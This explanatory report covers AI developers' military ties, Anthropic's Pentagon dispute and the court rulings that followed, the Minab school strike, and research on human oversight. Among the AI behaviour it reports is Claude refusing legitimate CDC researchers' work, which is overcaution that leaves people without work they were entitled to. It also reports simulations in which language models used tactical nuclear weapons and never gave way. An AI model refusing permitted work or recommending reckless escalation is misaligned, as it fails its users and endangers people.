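Partnerships with arms companies are the clearest evidence of weapons development, and these companies usually announce them. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI and the American company Anduril agreed to use AI in systems that defend US and allied forces against drones.

Meta works with Anduril on headsets for soldiers that use Llama and Meta's own hardware. Anduril won a $159 million prototype contract from the US Army to develop them with Meta. The companies envisage a soldier ordering a drone strike by voice and eye movement, with approval from the chain of command. Meta also has an indirect tie through its investment in Scale AI, which won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May 2026. The investment gives Meta a financial interest in the work but doesn't show that the Pentagon uses Meta's models, so it is better to record it separately.

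Mistral has military customers in several countries. In February 2025 it agreed to develop models with Helsing, a European company whose strike drones are in use in Ukraine. The models would help defence equipment interpret its surroundings, communicate with operators and make faster battlefield decisions. The following month, Mistral agreed to help Singapore's armed forces make sense of information and plan missions on computers cut off from the internet. Luxembourg's defence ministry signed a contract with Mistral in June 2025, and France's armed forces ministry signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. In May 2026 Mistral announced a five-year partnership with Airbus, including its defence business.

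Defence provides 10–15% of Mistral's revenue, so Mistral would lose a significant part of its business if it gave up that work. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million of OpenAI's contract over two years, the $100 million a year would have been about 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $10 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI could therefore drop the contract at little direct cost, although it might lose influence and future orders.

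Mistral also leaves more decisions about use to its customers. Chief executive Arthur Mensch said in May 2026, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business", and argued that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to make them. He accepted responsibility for choosing whom Mistral works with, and indicated that customers could build its smaller models into drones and autonomous weapons. Anthropic also says that governments, not companies, make military decisions, but it reserves the right to refuse certain uses. Mistral may be unable to see how some customers use its models, because they run them on isolated computers.

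### US allegations about Chinese developers

US officials have accused all three Chinese developers in the index of helping China's military. The accusations differ widely in their legal status and the evidence behind them.

The accusation against Z.ai is the most formal. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai and ten affiliated organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The department said they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but it didn't identify a weapon, a contract or a military unit in its stated reason. Z.ai said it strongly disagreed and that the decision lacked a factual basis.

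Alibaba has documented ties to the state-owned arms maker Norinco. The two companies founded a business together in 2015 and worked on satellite navigation in 2019. Neither fact shows that Alibaba supplies AI models to the army. In October 2025, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the department had concluded Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid China's military. The Financial Times then reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets, but said it could not verify the claims. Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and the leak a malicious attempt to undermine a trade deal.

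There is much better evidence that China's military uses DeepSeek's models than that the company helps the military. The Future of Life Institute cites press reports that Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle using DeepSeek's technology in February 2025, and that military hospitals use its models. Anyone can download these models, so neither case shows that DeepSeek was involved. A US official made a more serious claim in 2025, that the company had given China's military and intelligence services more than its open models, but the institute lists no document supporting this. DeepSeek did not reply to questions about the allegations. By June 2026 the US government had not put the company on any trade blacklist.

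The US government competes with China in AI and restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, so its claims about Chinese companies' military ties need independent evidence. The companies' denials don't settle the matter either, because a company would probably deny secret military work whether or not it was doing any.

### The grades applied to nine developers

The middle column below gives the tie closest to the use of force that a developer, its partner or its customer has confirmed.

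| Developer | Closest confirmed tie | Further reports and allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intelligence analysis and operational support on classified networks, before its exclusion | Support for targeting in Iran |
| OpenAI | Weapons development, for defence against drones | A disputed contract clause on refusals |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement for use of Gemini on classified networks | Object tracking under Google's cloud contract with Israel |
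| Meta | Weapons development, for soldiers' headsets | None in the institute's evidence |
| xAI | Office use, and an agreement for classified networks | None in the institute's evidence |
| Mistral | Weapons development, with Helsing | None in the institute's evidence |
| DeepSeek | None | Military use of its models; a US claim of direct help |
| Alibaba | Satellite navigation work with an arms maker | Support for Chinese military operations |
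| Z.ai | None | Help with military modernisation |

These grades describe the type of work, not how much harm it might do. OpenAI's anti-drone project counts as weapons development, but analysis on a classified network could contribute to far more deaths. The grades also change over time. For example, Anthropic's exclusion did not end all its military ties at once. In April 2026, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly still using Claude Mythos Preview.

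### Staff protests

The best-known staff protest over military AI succeeded. In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside Google saw it as a way into larger defence deals. Between 3,100 and 4,600 employees, depending on the count, signed a letter demanding that Google leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. At least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire in March 2019 and published the AI Principles that ruled out weapons. It also stopped competing for a $10 billion military cloud contract, saying the work might not fit those principles.

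Later protests achieved much less. Google dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after they protested against the Israeli cloud contract. In April 2026 about 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon. The Pentagon announced its agreement with Google for classified networks on 1 May.

Several things had changed since 2018. Far fewer people signed the 2026 letter, and Google had already removed the rule against weapons that protesters could once have cited. The Pentagon could also get similar models from other willing companies, so a refusal by Google would have made less difference. It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most, but the 2018 protest clearly had a lasting effect, because Google kept its ban on weapons for more than six years.

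## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use

In early 2026, Anthropic's managers refused a demand from the Pentagon, whereas at Google the opposition had come from employees trying to change their managers' minds. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and declaring Anthropic a national security risk under two different laws. A court in California struck down one declaration, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

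### What each side wanted

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a usage policy that always banned those two uses. In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss whether to add Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the talks. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans.

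Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models might remove the first objection, but they would not remove the second and might strengthen it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to letting a supplier decide which uses to allow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. When he met Amodei on 24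 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

Even if neither side wanted these uses, the bans could still restrict the Pentagon, because lawful surveillance can also be mass surveillance. For example, an agency might legally buy location data on millions of Americans and have an AI system search it for patterns. Parnell's statement would not clearly rule that out, but Anthropic would probably object.

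The best argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when the military relies on its AI but the supplier keeps control over which lawful uses to allow. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. Officers in a war may have little time to work out whether a company's terms allow what they are about to do. But the Pentagon could have avoided this uncertainty by changing suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

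Hegseth instead set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it still refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was dangerous and using the Act implied that it was indispensable. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

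### Whether the restrictions went further

After the talks broke down, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had wanted more than two bans. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote on 2 March that the company had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

The usage policy only partly supports Michael. In January 2026, the version for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It must also have contained restrictions beyond the two bans, because Anthropic later agreed to drop them. Michael could therefore fairly say that the old policy restricted more than the two bans covered, but Anthropic was no longer insisting on the other restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions apart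 from its usage policy.

Michael later explained his description by saying that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. This offer applied only to the bans and would have loosened them. Michael's description was exaggerated, but it had some basis, because an officer who needed an exception during an attack would have had to wait for the company's answer.

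He also complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude did in the raid. If Claude only analysed intelligence, the use would have been within Anthropic's policy.

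In the lawsuit, Michael said his complaint referred to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a military software supplier. Lin's judgment does not name the operation, so it is unclear from the judgment whether this was the Venezuelan raid. The evidence also does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use.

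### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

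On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designations under two laws. The first, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. Congress passed it in 2010, fearing that a globalised technology industry had left those systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of the title on public contracts, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, the 2018 Act could be used to exclude a company from all federal contracts, and the government had publicly used these powers only once before.

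Michael set out the Pentagon's written case for the section 3252 designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day after the designations, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day.

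Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 Act lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days. Anthropic filed that petition on 9 March and sued in northern California the same day over the other designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth.

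### The rulings in California

On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended all three measures while the case went on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her reasoning that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command. "Instead, these measures appear designed to punish Anthropic," she wrote. Michael called the ruling a disgrace and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

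On 27 August, Lin made the block permanent, deciding the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the limits of section 3252, and the law firm Jones Walker notes that each ground would have been enough by itself.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticising it. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements about military AI were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract under negotiation. She also found that the government's actions would deter an ordinary critic, which the government did not dispute. She found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because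 Anthropic was hostile in the press.

The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the two bans for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. No official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, but signing the contract would not have removed that risk.

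Some of the evidence on motive supports the government. Amodei's statement of 26 February both made a public criticism and refused the Pentagon's terms, so judging by its timing, the ban could have been a response to either. Two days earlier, Hegseth had threatened the designation as the penalty for refusing those terms, which helps the government's case, although newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

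Lin also examined whether Anthropic could do what Michael feared. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not contest evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version requires a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government instead argued that a future model might contain flaws that tests would miss, but it conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

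The remaining question was whether Anthropic could be an "adversary" under Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes Lin's answer that a supplier doesn't become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

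Lin also pointed to the government's later conduct. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It conflicts less with the fear that the D.C. Circuit relied on, that Claude might refuse an order in combat, because an agency can use a model to find software flaws without trusting it in battle.

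Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had violated the constitutional separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the second designation while they decided the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly. The refusal was not a ruling on the designation itself, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges acknowledged the petition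 raised "novel and difficult questions".

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation and Henderson dissented.

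Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, the majority wrote, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. Under this reading, it therefore didn't matter that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivering it, because training had already shaped how the model would behave.

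The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. Lin had treated what appear to be the same refusals as minor. Those refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about how a version built to refuse less would behave.

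Henderson thought section 4713, like section 3252, required malicious intent, and would have ruled the designation unlawful. The text gives her some support, because "sabotage" normally implies intent and courts often interpret a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" in light of the specific words before it. The majority's reading is also extremely broad, because any company that decides how its product works is arranging or controlling it. But Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "adversary", and Henderson's reading makes that change less important.

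The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but it found no connection between the two. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping the advance notice that the law requires, because notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If courts generally accept this reasoning, the right to advance notice will give little protection to a supplier when the official has already decided.

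### Why the courts disagreed

| | Northern California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation | The designation |
| Main reason for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
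| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | A harmless error |
| Result | Permanently blocked | Upheld, 2–1 |

Because the two laws are worded differently, one designation could fail and the other succeed. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none.

The courts' disagreement about free speech was mainly over what the evidence showed about Hegseth's motive. The laws' wording does not explain it, because the First Amendment applies equally to both. Part of the disagreement may come from what each court reviewed. Lin was judging a ban that reached civilian agencies and private business with no military purpose, and a ban that broad is hard to explain except as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was judging only an exclusion from Pentagon contracts, which looks much more like a customer rejecting a supplier.

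Both rulings can apply at once, with the Pentagon allowed to keep Anthropic out of its contracts while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a defence contractor may still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and need not remove it from Pentagon work until a contracting officer gives written instructions. Steptoe reports that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

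The financial damage was also smaller than Anthropic had feared. The company had told the California court that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. With the ban mostly suspended, it took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and a smaller company facing similar worries might not have survived long enough to benefit from the injunction.

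On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court itself had called the questions novel, which makes the government's position difficult to defend.

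By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample. A rehearing would give other suppliers a clearer idea of what they may refuse.

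### Whether other developers' limits bind the Pentagon

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to supply AI models for classified networks after Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard contract term. The table compares their publicly known limits with the two that Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Developer | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Known means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned | Banned | Contract only |
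| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance banned | In the March version, banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Contract, cloud-only supply and OpenAI's own safeguards |
| Google | Public statement of opposition | Public statement of opposition to use without appropriate human oversight | None known |
| xAI | No limit known | No limit known | None known |

A public statement like Google's does not bind the Pentagon, because the Pentagon never agreed to it. Google's classified contract may contain firmer terms, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI's limits appear to be in its contract, although the March version of its weapons limit depended partly on the Pentagon's own policies. Its ban on intentional surveillance is firmer, but would be hard to enforce because OpenAI would have to show what an agency intended.

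In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He wrote it within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to a rival, and the known terms only partly support his criticism. OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, but its means of enforcement may be stronger. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov or block a banned use, so its bans depended on the Pentagon's good faith or on somebody reporting a breach. If OpenAI really runs its own safeguards on a cloud service, it could stop some forbidden requests automatically.

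The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes any such safeguard riskier for the supplier. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could use the same reasoning against OpenAI's filters. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the majority's reasoning has no clear exception for companies on better terms with the government.

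A supplier's remaining protection is that the Pentagon may need its AI. Michael said in May that the department had depended on Anthropic alone for AI in its classified systems, and that this would never happen again. The department had by then announced agreements with eight other companies, so each of them would find it harder to insist on a limit on military use than Anthropic had in February.

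## Judging what military ties do to risk and responsibility

Anthropic's two bans did not cover the use of Claude that has since caused the most controversy. On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces reportedly used Claude to help choose targets. One strike that morning hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody outside the government knows whether Claude had any part in that strike, but what has become public about the strike is relevant to most of the arguments for and against military work.

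### The case for working with armed forces

In a democracy, voters elect the government that decides on defence, but not the managers of AI companies. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether he was comfortable with Claude helping to kill people more quickly, he answered, "You basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

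This argument depends on voters and legislators being able to find out what the military did. By 12 March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon about the strike, and the House letter asked whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Hegseth's advisers later told Pentagon staff that they meant to hold back the investigators' report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide on war, but Americans had to vote without the official findings.

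The second argument is that rivals will use AI anyway. Amodei says that democracies must be able to defend Taiwan and Ukraine, and that a stronger United States deters wars. ChatBIT showed that China's army is interested. But this doesn't mean that every military use of AI makes a country safer. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and that Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A war over Taiwan would be very different, and speed might matter more there.

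Supporters also argue that careful suppliers keep careless ones out. This only works if the customer keeps a supplier that insists on care, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed up eight other companies. Anthropic had some bargaining power for a while. Olson (2026) reports in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Claude was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. A company also can't easily claim both that its participation is vital to national defence and that its refusal would change nothing because others would step in.

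Contact with the state may also improve security. A company with cleared staff can learn about foreign attempts to steal its weights, and officials can learn early about dangerous capabilities. These benefits are a good reason for government testing and joint work on cyber defence, but neither activity requires a company to help with targeting. CAISI, for example, tested Kimi K3 even though its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese and does not supply the Pentagon.

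### The case against

Critics worry that armed forces will press developers to supply systems that are not reliable enough. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that researchers have warned that a model's invented answers could be deadly in military use, while Pentagon officials consider the companies' safeguards unnecessary. The danger of an unreliable system depends on how people use its output. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. That may be acceptable if analysts use the tool to decide where to look, but not if people approve its suggestions without checking them.

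It is harder to show that military ties speed up an arms race. Critics would need evidence that other countries would slow down if American suppliers held back. The Chinese researchers published their paper on ChatBIT about a year before the Pentagon's awards of July 2025, so those awards did not start the competition, though they may have intensified it.

There is much better evidence that secrecy prevents outside review. Investigators worked out a great deal about the Minab strike from satellite images, videos and missile fragments, but none of this shows what the software recommended or who approved the strike. Secrecy therefore hides the information people would need to judge an AI supplier.

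The most serious objection to military ties is that a supplier becomes complicit in unlawful killing. The strength of this objection depends on what the model contributed, what the supplier could foresee and what it could have prevented.

### What is known about Minab

| Finding | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Missile fragments, video and a preliminary military inquiry | Well established, though the US government has not accepted responsibility |
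| The site had visibly been a school for years | Satellite images and the school's own website | Well established |
| Targeting data still described it as a military site | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Widely reported |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation | Reported; Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
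| US forces used Claude in the Iran campaign | Several news organisations | Widely reported |
| A person made the final decision | General statements by Cooper and Amodei | Claimed, with no public record of the approval |
| Claude helped select the school | None | Unknown |

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation and draws on interviews with officials involved in it. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but walls separated the two by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Staff later entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the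 first day.

Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours. Before the attack on Iran, staff did much of that work in several minutes with Maven. Some expected the software to flag stale information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

CNN's sources gave a different account in July. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts may describe different software. Better alerts would help if staff had no warning, but would do little if officials overrode the warnings they had.

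Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten of these staff to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though the Los Angeles Times notes that a review might not have caught the error.

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It accused the United States of acting recklessly by attacking despite knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission said US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. That is hard to reconcile with accounts that blame only an old database entry. The White House dismissed the report,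 and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

News organisations also give different accounts of Claude's work in the campaign. According to Olson, The Wall Street Journal listed intelligence assessment, target identification and battle simulation. Military Times says that Claude ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. These accounts range from helping an analyst search to recommending whom to attack, so it is difficult to say how much responsibility Anthropic bears for the campaign.

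### What Anthropic could see and stop

The Pentagon used Claude through secure software that Palantir and Amazon operated (Fortune, 2026), so Anthropic could not see individual requests. In February, Anthropic claimed to have enough visibility into Pentagon operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude, but a source told Axios they doubted this (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Amodei's later answers support that doubt. When Bloomberg asked him in June about Claude's role at Minab, he said, "we don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used".

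He also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies. The company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that a company can't know whether anyone obeyed the principle without knowing how the military used its model. Amodei did say "I think", and he may have been relying on the military's general assurances, such as Cooper's public statement that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. But Anthropic had no independent evidence about this strike.

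Even if Amodei was right, his answer shows a gap in the policy. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent AI from helping to select a school as a target by mistake if a person approves the strike.

Anthropic also had no quick way to stop the military from using Claude, and US forces used it in Iran hours after Trump had ordered agencies to stop. OpenAI's cloud safeguards might block some forbidden requests, but they would probably have missed an error like the one at Minab. A request to summarise intelligence about a naval base looks like ordinary permitted work, and the filter could not detect that the base was now a school.

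A supplier can do more before delivery, such as testing how the model handles outdated records, making it display the age of each piece of intelligence and demanding access to the findings whenever a strike kills civilians. After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, so AI could also make targeting safer. But Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

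### What human control requires

A system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot act until a person approves. The person has real control only if they have enough time, some information that does not come from the system, and the freedom to say no.

The figures for Iran raise doubts about whether people had enough time to review each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, though this doesn't measure the time spent on each, because many people worked at once and had prepared targets in advance. Still, Feldstein says that operators get very little time to review each target, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute fears that approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones.

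Outdated information may have been the bigger problem at Minab. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target, but if they all rely on the same wrong entry, several reviewers are little safer than one. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

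Experiments show that people often defer to a machine even when they have evidence of their own. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), 558 people played drone operators. They briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether a target was hostile, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers, and they had much less information than a real targeting team.

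Knowing a little about AI may worsen over-reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course for military staff could therefore do more harm than good.

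Deference to AI explains only part of what went wrong at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, officials also ignored a machine's warnings when heeding them would have slowed the work. A commander under pressure may accept targets suggested by software but overrule automated warnings about them, so training people to be more sceptical of AI would not be enough.

### Language models in simulated crises

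Armed forces could also ask a language model whether to escalate a conflict, and researchers have simulated such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline, so a test without time pressure could make a model look safer than it is.

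*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended significantly less escalation than Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and a small Llama model. The models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. These differences partly support the argument about careful suppliers, because the choice of model changes the advice. But newer models have replaced all seven, and a later Claude was among those that escalated in Payne's games.

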